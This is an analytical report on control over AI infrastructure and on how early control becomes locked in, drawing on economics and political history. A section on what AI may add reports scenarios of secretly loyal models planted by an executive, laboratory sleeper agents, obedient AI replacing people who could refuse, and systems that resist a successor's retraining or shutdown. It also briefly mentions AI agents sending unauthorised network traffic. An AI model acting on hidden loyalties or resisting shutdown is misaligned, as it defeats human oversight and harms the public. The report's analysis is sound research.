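# Contesting and Reversing Early Control over Powerful AI Infrastructure

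## What is controlled, who controls it, and what reversal would mean

AI infrastructure is everything a developer needs to build and run capable artificial intelligence: specialised chips, data centres, electricity, model weights, and the systems through which people use a finished model. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute (the processing capacity of AI chips) can run the model. In late 2026, a few companies, most of them American, hold most of this infrastructure, and a few governments decide what those companies may build and where they may sell. Most people affected by the resulting systems never agreed to this arrangement, and it is an open question whether they can still change it. Earlier efforts to change who controlled telephone networks, communications satellites and the internet's addressing system had mixed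 results.

Control means the effective power to decide what the infrastructure does, who may use it, and when it stops. Formal power is what the rules allow someone to decide, which can differ a lot from what that person can bring about. In 2020 Facebook set up an Oversight Board as a sort of supreme court for its decisions about content, with funding that eventually passed $200 million. The political scientist Stanger (2026) recounts in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting the board.

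*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, under which control exists only where identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt it in time to change the outcome, and where those people are accountable for failing to act. By that standard, a fair amount of what is called control over AI is only influence. The paper finds that these powers are divided among different groups. Companies build and decide, independent evaluators can examine and warn but cannot stop anything, and governments can regulate only inside their borders.

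### Five layers and their holders

Chip supply is the most concentrated layer. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and chips from the American designer Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The US government influences this layer through export controls, which determine which chips Nvidia may sell to China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers may still generally rent compute in data centres abroad, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions checks, so the controls restrict possession more than use.

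Most AI compute belongs to five "hyperscalers", the American companies with the largest fleets of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share of the world total rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Google alone has roughly a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (the usual yardstick for comparing different makes). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), though that total includes some things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

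National shares are just as lopsided, though they depend on what is counted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China at 15%. Epoch AI has since estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Chinese companies own only about 5%, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of the compute in China. The European Union hosts less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

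Owning the machines and deciding what they compute are separate powers. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the suppliers' names come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use, Dec 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
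| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The intervals overlap too much to tell which of the top developers was ahead. The right-hand column shows clearer differences. Stanger writes that the firm that trains a frontier model also owns the infrastructure it runs on. This fits Google well, but OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so anyone objecting to what they do with it faces both the developer and the hardware's owner. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or ranks advertisements and posts.

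A data centre's landlord may be more than one party. Outside investors sometimes co-own a site through a joint venture, as they will with Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, and a company can pledge a cluster of chips to its lenders as collateral. Public authorities also have some control, since a site needs a permit and usually a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life and found that a one-year delay would cost it $543 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Their model rests on public data and many contestable assumptions, as they acknowledge, but the comparison gives some idea of how much leverage officials have when they can delay an application.

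Model weights are the third layer. Developers keep the weights of most frontier models to themselves. Cloud companies host many of these models for their own customers, so copies presumably sit on hardware that the developer does not own, and the developer must rely on contracts and security measures rather than possession to control them. Anyone may download and run open-weight models, however, and nobody can recall the copies. Stanger notes that new laptops can run a model with 120 billion parameters, but cautions that an AI agent on a personal machine may still operate under permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise.

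Access, the fourth layer, concerns who may use a model and on what terms. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its most capable model publicly and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger grants that this may have been the responsible course but objects that one private firm made such a large decision alone. An executive order of 2 June then created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the US government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency designates through a classified procedure. In China the Cyberspace Administration reviews models before the public can use them. Ordinary users have little control over access. They can switch providers, but they cannot take with them the history that made a system useful to them.

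The fifth layer consists of the votes and board seats that govern the companies. Anthropic gave an unusually clear view of one such arrangement in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its seven co-founders, through an entity called Founder LLC, will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. All the shares on offer to the public will together carry 49.9%, as Financial Express explained in *Anthropic IPO*, so nobody can buy a majority on the stock market. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, and the class of stock meant for strategic business partners carries no general vote, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

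On paper, the trust has the final say over who runs Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, a structure that companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers, as The Standard noted in *Who controls powerful AI?* Founder control of this kind is common in technology companies, but the trust is less familiar.

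### No founding act

These holdings built up without an overall plan, through investments, contracts, permits and export rules that each had their own parties and reasons. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes how the big cloud companies gave up arm's-length dealing and began to partner with, invest in and acquire firms at every level of the supply chain. Contracts then extend these positions for years. At the end of September 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, had purchase commitments of $924 billion, with another $152 billion in leases yet to begin and other obligations, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, 2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

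Permits and public procedures partly determined where AI data centres were built. In June 2025 OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips, and the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan for "AI gigafactories". By December, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Export rules also affected who supplied computing power. When tighter American controls led to a pause in official Nvidia sales to China, Huawei became the leading source of AI compute there, at least by rated performance.

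Stanger calls the result a constitution that private firms are writing without the citizens. Like a constitution, such arrangements can long outlast the intentions behind them. But the comparison fails on what matters most to an objector, because a constitution has a text, a date and usually an amendment procedure. The founding allocation of AI infrastructure, meaning the first settled distribution of control, consists of thousands of separate instruments, each with its own term and forum. It is therefore harder to challenge as a whole, though challenging individual instruments may be easier.

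Whether control has settled at all is open to dispute. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, everything in place at the end of 2025 would make up less than a tenth of the stock two years later. Vertesi and colleagues hold that networks of power remain open to challenge while they are still being assembled, provided that critics target the financing and alliances rather than the features of particular products. But the commitments of Alphabet and Anthropic suggest that control is already settling, because today's dominant companies have claimed many of the machines that will be built in 2027 and 2028.

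### Four things an objector may want

Contesting an allocation of control means challenging it in a forum that can change it, such as a court, a regulator, a legislature or a shareholders' meeting. An open letter does not count as a contest, though it may lead to one. Reversing an allocation means taking control away from its holder by transferring, dividing or dispersing it. A partial change is called a revision. People with the same complaint often want different remedies.

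Some challengers would leave the holder in place but give the people affected by its decisions a say in them. A small example from a related field is Taiwan's response to the deepfake investment scams that spread there in 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs convened a representative group of 447 citizens to deliberate on what platforms should have to do. Nearly nine in ten supported requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content, and within months the government had written the group's concerns into anti-fraud law. The citizens had a say because a ministry with legislative backing chose to listen, whereas Facebook's Oversight Board had no comparable backing.

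Others would settle for a limit that forbids the holder from doing something, or requires it to stop when a named outsider orders it to. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor with the authority to stop a system, and they insist that this authority must be used or tested to be credible. A limit leaves ownership, profits and day-to-day direction unchanged, which makes it less disruptive than the alternatives but also easier for the holder to weaken over time.

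Transfer goes further by giving control to another holder, such as a competitor, a trust, a state or an international body. This addresses the objection that the wrong party has control, but not the objection that no one should have so much of it, because the new holder has the same control as the old one.

Stanger proposes dispersing control through a federation of small AI systems run by libraries, tribal nations, union locals and similar bodies. Open protocols would connect the systems, and users would have a right to move their data between providers. She estimates that a founding group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1–1.5 billion over three years, and the full federation $50–75 billion over five. Per year, the larger sum is at most about 2% of the industry's spending on infrastructure. Stanger cites this figure as evidence that the plan is affordable, but it also shows how little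 the plan would take away from anyone. The federation could give towns and libraries an alternative, but the present holders would keep all their chips, and control would shift only as far as users chose to leave them.

These aims can also conflict. A supervisor can enforce a limit against five companies far more easily than against everyone who has downloaded a set of weights. Stanger recognizes this difficulty and would restrict the most dangerous capabilities to users who prove who and where they are. Even her dispersed system therefore needs someone to control access, so the objector can still ask who that should be.

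### One data centre, three holders

Suppose one company owns a data centre, a developer leases all of it to train and run a model, and a state licenses the site. A court orders the owner to sell, and a rival buys the data centre. The lease continues under the new owner, so the developer still decides what the chips compute. The change of ownership therefore does nothing for someone whose complaint was about the model.

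If the developer loses the lease, it still has its weights and will serve the same users from different machines if it can find capacity elsewhere, while the building's owner looks for another tenant. The state can withdraw the licence and close the site. That hurts both companies, but it doesn't give the state a copy of the weights or any say over the model at the developer's other sites. A new majority on the developer's board could rewrite the model's rules within a day, but the building, the lease and the licence would stay as they were, and the developer would still owe rent.

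Real arrangements are more complicated than this. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which has its own AI developer, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A change of control at SpaceX would therefore also change who two of its competitors rent from. Control of one layer can also bring influence over another. A state that can close a site may agree to leave it open in return for a promise about the model, and a cloud company may seek a similar promise when a lease comes up for renewal. This influence has to be bargained for, and the bargaining works only while the other side has no other site or provider to turn to.

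Whether early control over AI can be reversed therefore needs a separate answer for each layer. The answer depends on who has the standing and the power to revise control, what burden the revision would impose and on whom, and how long the chance will last. Control is locked in when no challenger can bear the burden of changing who holds it or force others to bear it. Some changes must happen early, while others may have to wait. Anyone who wants to keep a model's weights in few hands must act before their release, because a release cannot be undone. Someone who wants a different majority at Anthropic may have to wait until the founders leave, and will then face a staggered board.

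## How early control becomes hard to undo

Lock-in can happen without anyone planning it. Many products become more useful as more people adopt them, because engineers learn from experience, suppliers make compatible parts, and workers train on whatever employers already own. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. As a result, a small early lead can grow until rivals can't realistically catch up.

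### A lead that feeds itself

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard model of this process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users prefer A and half prefer B. Each user picks whichever technology offers the higher payoff when they arrive, and then keeps it. The payoff combines the user's taste with a bonus that rises with the number of earlier adopters of that technology.

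Suppose a user's favourite of two technologies is worth 5 more to her than the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| User who prefers A | 5 + 0.5 × A's adopters | 0.5 × B's adopters |
| User who prefers B | 0.5 × A's adopters | 5 + 0.5 × B's adopters |

While A leads by fewer than 10 adopters, everyone chooses the technology they prefer. At a lead of 10, A's extra adopters add 5 to its value, which leaves a user who prefers B indifferent between the two. At a lead of 11, that user chooses A, the lead grows to 12, and everyone afterwards chooses A too. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online exposition, gives the general condition that the market locks in once the lead exceeds the preference gap divided by the gain per adopter, here 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10.

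Before that point, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. If users who face a tie follow their own taste, the standard formula for such games gives A a 50% chance of winning at the start, 73% once it leads by 5, and 95% once it leads by 10. On average, 121 users arrive before the market locks in. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one, because that depends on the order in which users arrive.

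In an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) points out that once the market has locked in, the gap in value widens with every adopter. A small subsidy for the loser then has no effect, but a large one can swing the whole market and drive out the leader. The example above gives some idea of how large it must be. When A leads by 30, a user who likes B still gets 10 more from A, and a user who likes A gets 20 more. A challenger who paid each newcomer just enough to choose B would spend about 205 to bring the lead down to 10. Starting from a lead of 90, three times as large, would cost about 2,020, roughly ten times as much. In either case the challenger would only have reopened the contest, and A would still win it 21 times out of 22.

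Arthur's model leaves out several things that matter for AI. Nobody in it owns the technologies, so nobody can sell below cost to build an early lead or cut prices to recover from a late start, as AI companies can. Its users also can't delay choosing a technology, and they never switch afterward.

He did not think every technology behaves this way. Most ways of generating power become more expensive as they spread, because they raise the price of their inputs or, like hydroelectric dams, run out of good sites. Land and electricity for data centres probably resemble this case, since each new site makes the next grid connection harder to get. The software developers write for one make of chip, or the products people build on one company's model, look more like technologies A and B. Two technologies can also share a market if the benefits of adoption level off or if each technology suits different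 users. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted into the 1920s because they could handle different grades of cotton, and AI models with different strengths might coexist for the same reason.

### Keyboards and reactors

Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the bars of his typewriter from jamming, and Remington's factory produced about a thousand machines with his layout. Employers bought them, typists learned on them, and other manufacturers copied the layout. Arthur mentions a rival, the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, which was reportedly 35% faster but never caught on. In 1985, the economic historian Paul David made QWERTY the standard example of path dependence, in which early and perhaps accidental events fix a later outcome.

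Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990, in *The Fable of the Keys*. They found that the evidence for the Dvorak layout came largely from trials connected to August Dvorak, and that a more careful American government test in 1956 had found no benefit in retraining typists. They later argued that lock-in is a market failure only when people could have known about a better option and switched to it at a worthwhile cost, but did not. They considered convincing cases rare, because if a switch would bring large gains, somebody can usually profit by organising it, for instance by lending out machines or paying for training.

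Much of this dispute matters little to someone objecting to a holder of AI infrastructure, who need not show that a company's product is worse than its rivals'. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that QWERTY is wasteful, but nobody denies that it lasted. Their point about profit matters more. An entrepreneur can make money by offering customers an alternative to a slow or expensive product, but it is less clear who would make money by freeing the public from an unaccountable holder that sells a good product at a fair price.

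Nuclear power is a weightier example. Most commercial reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) reports that experts considered this design inferior to some alternatives. The US Navy had adopted it early to meet its own needs for submarines and had developed it heavily. Light-water reactors were already entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, so the Navy's choice largely determined what everyone else used.

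The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International attributes the persistence of reactor designs partly to learning, since operating experience has made successive reactors more productive, and partly to expectations. When choosing the wrong technology would be very costly, buyers look for the one they expect others to choose. Arthur thought such expectations could be self-fulfilling even when they had very little basis. The huge purchase commitments of today's AI companies may have a similar effect by persuading customers and lenders that these companies will still be dominant in 2030.

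### The cost of leaving

Increasing returns attract new users, and switching costs then make it hard for them to leave. A hospital or ministry that adopts an AI model adapts its procedures to the model, trains it further on its own material, builds up a library of instructions that work, and connects other software to it. The organization loses much of that work if it changes supplier. Sellers can anticipate this, and economists have described a common pattern in which a firm offers generous terms to win customers, then raises its prices once they are committed.

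Switching costs also weaken customers who stay. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer that decides how closely to monitor the vendor. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can act on the evidence, such as by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. In the model, the customer's effective recourse equals its full recourse divided by one plus the switching cost, so a switching cost of 1 halves it. As switching costs rise, the customer monitors less, so the vendor is less likely to be caught and spends less on prevention.

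Burnat and Davidson's worked example starts from a 60% chance of harm if the vendor does nothing. Without independent audits, the vendor reduces that chance to 37% when the switching cost is 9, and to 27% when it is 1. Adding strong independent audits brings the chance to zero, even though the customer has stopped monitoring. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the figures don't measure any real market. But the model explains how a vendor can meet every documentation requirement while its customers gradually lose the ability to hold it to any other requirement.

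Complaints may therefore become less frequent just as control becomes harder to challenge. Customers who cannot leave have little reason to collect evidence, so a regulator that relies on them for evidence will receive less.

Switching costs only partly explain why early control lasts. They bind only existing customers, and in a market growing several-fold a year, most future users have not yet chosen a provider. A company that relied on switching costs alone would still have to compete for these newcomers. Rapid turnover of chips and leading models can also force existing customers to reconsider their provider.

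### Holders who rewrite the rules

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that early advantages last longer in politics than in markets, because political institutions face much weaker pressure from competitors offering something better. Most political changes require many people to act together, and each has reason to wait for the others. Voters often struggle to tell which institution caused a bad outcome, and politicians seldom accept immediate drawbacks for benefits that arrive after they leave office. The designers of institutions also make them hard to change in order to bind their successors. People in authority can use it to change the rules in their favour, which turns a modest advantage into a larger one.

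Companies also have rules about how fast anyone can change the rules, such as the staggered board terms that will take effect at Anthropic after most of its founders leave.

An AI system can acquire similar protection without any rule if others come to depend on it. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) says that a system has become infrastructure once other organisations arrange their work around it, access to it determines who can take part in an activity, and replacing it would seriously disrupt them. Herrera offers these as conceptual criteria and leaves others to test them. They suggest why a government might hesitate to act against a company whose systems run the government's benefits office.

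### Losing the vote and keeping the power

A challenger may win the formal contest and find that little has changed. Acemoglu and Robinson's *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006) uses the American South as its main example. Before the Civil War, the region depended on slavery and cotton, and its income per head was about 70% of the national level. The war abolished slavery and gave freed slaves the vote. But the planter elite blocked the distribution of land, took the vote away again through literacy tests and poll taxes, and used legal restrictions and violence to keep a low-wage farm economy in place. In the 1940s, income per head was still only about half the national level.

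Acemoglu and Robinson explain this with a model of a small elite and many citizens, in which the side with more total power chooses the economic rules. The elite gains power by spending on lobbying, bribery or force. The citizens' power depends partly on luck, because they only occasionally manage to organise, and partly on a fixed advantage they have only under democracy. Citizens spend nothing on influence because there are so many of them that one person's contribution would change nothing, whereas each member of the elite has a large stake and few partners to share the cost with.

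Suppose that democracy gives citizens 10 extra units of power, and that each unit of elite spending buys 2 units. The elite then spends 5 more in total, which returns its chance of getting the economic policy it wants to exactly what it was before the reform, even though citizens now have more formal power. This happens because the reform changes neither what the elite gains by winning nor the price of influence. The elite keeps spending until one more unit of spending brings in only one more unit of expected gain, and it reaches that point at the same odds as before.

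Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) show in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* that a complete offset is a special case. It requires, among other things, that money buys as much influence after the reform as before. If democracy makes influence more expensive, citizens gain something, though less than the formal change suggests.

A modest gain in citizens' formal power can backfire, because the elite foresees having to spend more in every future period of democracy and fights harder now to prevent it. This result holds when money buys as much influence under democracy as it does under elite rule; otherwise the effect could go either way. If the gain is large enough, resistance is no longer worth what the elite would have to spend, and the change can become permanent, although that may also depend on whether people expect it to last.

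The southern order ended when several things changed together. Machines began to pick cotton, which made cheap labour less valuable. Black workers moved north, the civil rights movement organised those who remained, and the federal government intervened. In the model, these changes reduce either what the elite gains from control or its ability to buy influence. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that reforms that reduce both at once are more likely to work than a change in voting rules alone. The history is consistent with their model, but they did not test the model against other explanations.

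They also describe another way to get the same disappointing result. The old elite loses power, but its successors find the existing arrangements useful and keep them. An objector who transfers AI infrastructure to a new holder runs this risk, especially if the new holder has the same reasons to use it as the old one.

The model fits AI companies only in part. As in the model, a few holders would lose a great deal from a reversal, while hundreds of millions of users would each gain a little. But the model treats the elite as one side, and today's holders compete with one another. A company that would suffer from a rival's dominance has the money and the motive to fund a challenge. Acemoglu and Robinson's offset is therefore most worrying where the holders share an interest, such as defeating a limit that would apply to all of them.

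### What AI may add

Everything so far would also apply to railways or telephone networks. Several writers argue that advanced AI would add other ways for control to become entrenched, some much harder to reverse. They reason mostly about systems more capable than those that existed when they wrote, so their claims need to be distinguished from the trends they build on.

**Automated research.** In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. If this continues until AI systems contribute as much to research as people do, combined research effort would start to grow at roughly the AI rate, and a century of technological progress might fit into a decade. The argument draws on past trends,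 but their continuation past human level is a forecast. The computing power used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms have made each unit more productive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that depend on expensive or lengthy experiments.

Political institutions would not speed up along with the technology. If technological progress accelerated tenfold, a three-year court case would span thirty years' worth of developments. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare such an acceleration to being awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day while technology changes at its usual pace.

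A leading company might also pull away from its rivals. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, suggests that once AI outperforms human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve its algorithms much faster than anyone else. Rivals may automate their own research soon afterwards, but even if they stayed the same number of months behind, the delay would matter more than it does now. If two companies are six months apart and both begin to progress ten times faster, the follower is behind by what used to be five years of progress. Unlike the leader in Arthur's model, such a company could extend its lead without gaining customers, as long as it had the compute to run its own systems.

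**Replacing the people who can refuse.** Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check, because a leader could replace these people with systems that obey one person. Competition might push armies to adopt such systems before anyone had settled how they should behave. In one of Forethought's scenarios, designers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority when the two conflict. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, and a leader could eventually do without even the supporters who had helped him gain power.

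This would weaken the citizens in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The one source of power they have under every regime is the chance that they will organise and refuse to cooperate, and it depends on the elite needing them for something. The argument assumes very thorough automation. A ruler who replaced his army with machines would still depend on the people who supply chips, electricity and repairs, and they could refuse until he had replaced them too.

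**Hidden loyalties.** A developer could also build systems that secretly serve one person. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive replaces senior engineers with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, eventually including models that other institutions buy. An army might then own and formally command machines that would side with the executive in a crisis. A court order or a new board would not reveal these loyalties.

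Researchers have built "sleeper agents" in the laboratory, models that conceal their real goal until they get a chance to act on it. It is much harder to determine whether a hidden goal could survive repeated retraining and outside inspection across several generations of systems. Forethought expects detection to be difficult, particularly if the developer is technically far ahead of the inspectors.

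The three main risks in Forethought's report are openly loyal AI workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Forethought acknowledged that all three required AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. The first two also require governments or armies to put such systems in important roles.

**Regimes that can be copied.** Dictatorships have usually weakened over time, partly because dictators die. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists ageing and death among the past sources of political instability, along with foreign intervention and social or technological changes that favour new values. It argues that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do the intellectual work people do), could make institutions far more stable. For this, a regime must preserve a record of its goals, carry them out faithfully,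 and prevent anyone from disrupting it. Copying helps with the first two. A human heir has his own ideas, but an AI system that holds a ruler's instructions can exist in many identical copies, and if one is damaged or altered, it can be restored from the others.

Preventing disruption is a different problem, because perfect copies do not stop a foreign power from invading. A lasting regime would need either no strong rivals or a settlement with them. Finnveden and colleagues treat whether such a regime is feasible separately from whether it is likely. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main discussion of the point was "pretty hand-wavy". We cannot settle the matter from historical cases, since no regime has had the technology.

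Copying can just as easily make widely dispersed control hard to reverse, as the release of open-weight models already does. People who fear either concentrated or dispersed control may be tempted to rush towards the other.

### Signs that control is hardening

The conditions below can arise in any order, and some reinforce others. For example, a holder whose customers cannot leave has steadier income to spend on influence and research. The first five conditions have precedents outside AI, while the last four are supported mainly by argument.

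| Condition | A sign that it has arrived | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's head start outweighs users' own preferences | Newcomers who prefer a rival's product choose the leader anyway, and a modest discount from the rival doesn't change their minds | Arthur's model; keyboards and reactors, though economists dispute the keyboard case |
| Customers cannot take their work elsewhere | They stay after a price rise or a worsening of terms, and stop checking the vendor's claims | Experience in other markets; a model for AI |
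| Public services depend on one system | Officials cannot name a substitute that they could bring into use without suspending the service | Studies of older infrastructure |
| The holder can change the rules for challenging it | An amendment needs the holder's consent, or the holder decides what auditors may see | Pierson's argument; company charters |
| Holders can buy back what they lose formally | After a reform, their spending on influence rises and their decisions stay the same | The American South; Acemoglu and Robinson's model |
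| The holder's own AI speeds up its research and rivals have nothing comparable | The gap between its unreleased models and everyone else's best grows with each generation | Forecasts from current trends |
| The holder no longer needs people who might refuse | A mass resignation or strike would not interrupt its operations | Argument about future systems |
| Only the holder can examine what its systems are loyal to | The same company builds, tests and certifies each new model, using its previous models to do so | Argument, with laboratory demonstrations of hidden goals |
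| Systems go on carrying out a former leader's orders | A lawful successor cannot retrain them, replace them or switch them off | Argument about future systems |

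## Estimating how much time there is to object

Anyone who objects to an allocation of control has to compare how fast the holder's advantage becomes hard to reverse with how fast a court, legislature or board can change the allocation. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI developers to publish a similar pair of figures, how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check it. An objector has to measure a longer period than the check, from the first sign of trouble to the day a remedy takes effect. Even recognising the problem can be slow. Engineers at OpenAI saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

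### What wears out and what lasts

Holders must eventually replace their chips, and each round of buying gives a regulator, lender or supplier a chance to set new terms. Estimates of when chips will need replacing differ widely, partly because a chip's "life" can mean several things. Chips can keep working for many years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google's cloud service retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight, although the chips still worked. Companies assume shorter lives in their accounts. Microsoft uses six years for servers and chips, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*, and Amazon cut its figure for some servers from six years to five in 2025 (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

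Economic life matters more for control and is harder to estimate. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that a chip can become obsolete while it still runs, because newer chips do the same work for less money. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks this happens well before the five or six years assumed in company accounts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a financial interest in the question, claimed in October 2026 that the company's chips now last eight years or more, according to the news report *Nvidia* (2026).

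Market prices have supported each side in turn. Rents for Nvidia's 2020 and 2022 chips had slumped by November 2025. Eleven months later, Mark Zuckerberg said that even an H100, one of the 2022 chips, was worth more than a year before because compute was still scarce. In *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, Feeley (2026) takes this as partial support for treating chips more like buildings than perishable goods.

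Chip life matters less to an objector than to an investor while the industry is growing so fast. At the recent rate of growth, everything that was running four years ago amounts to less than 1% of what runs today, even if none of it has been switched off, so for now the chances to intervene come from expansion. Chip life will matter more once growth slows. Suppose a five-year lawsuit begins when a fleet's chips are evenly mixed in age. If chips last four years, none of them will still be running when the lawsuit ends, but if they last eight years, more than a third will be.

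Sites last much longer than the chips in them. In 2026 Microsoft raised the expected life of its offices and data centres from 15 years to 25, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. The new figure is probably generous, since a 2024 study put the typical life of a data centre at 10 to 15 years, and assuming a longer life lowers the costs a company reports each year. Still, whoever has a building and a grid connection can usually install new chips there, though Rajgopal warns that these may need different power and cooling.

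A newcomer has to wait for both a data centre and the electricity to run it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning and the roughly one year it takes to build up to full capacity. Individual projects vary a lot. OpenAI, for example, powered up the first phase of its Abilene site in 13 months. New electricity supply can take longer. In 2024, American power projects of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for permission to connect to the grid, then another 35 months to begin operating.

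Contracts fall somewhere between chips and buildings. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that customers had already committed to many of the chips it was buying for most of their useful life, which by Microsoft's figure means more than three years. Holders can sign such contracts quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A challenge that took a year would have to deal with contracts signed after it began.

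### The leading model changes often

Models are replaced much faster than the infrastructure they run on. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from the end of that lead to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

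These figures overstate how often the leading company changes, because a company can overtake itself. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1 led for a combined 194 days. The index also counts any gain, however small, as a change of leader. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025 by about 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Still, on Epoch AI's scores, Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025, lost it in December, regained it in February 2026 and lost it again in March.

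Another measure is the lag between closed and open-weight models, which indicates how long a capability takes to become available to anyone with suitable hardware. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

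The real gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more for public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

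### How long earlier challenges took

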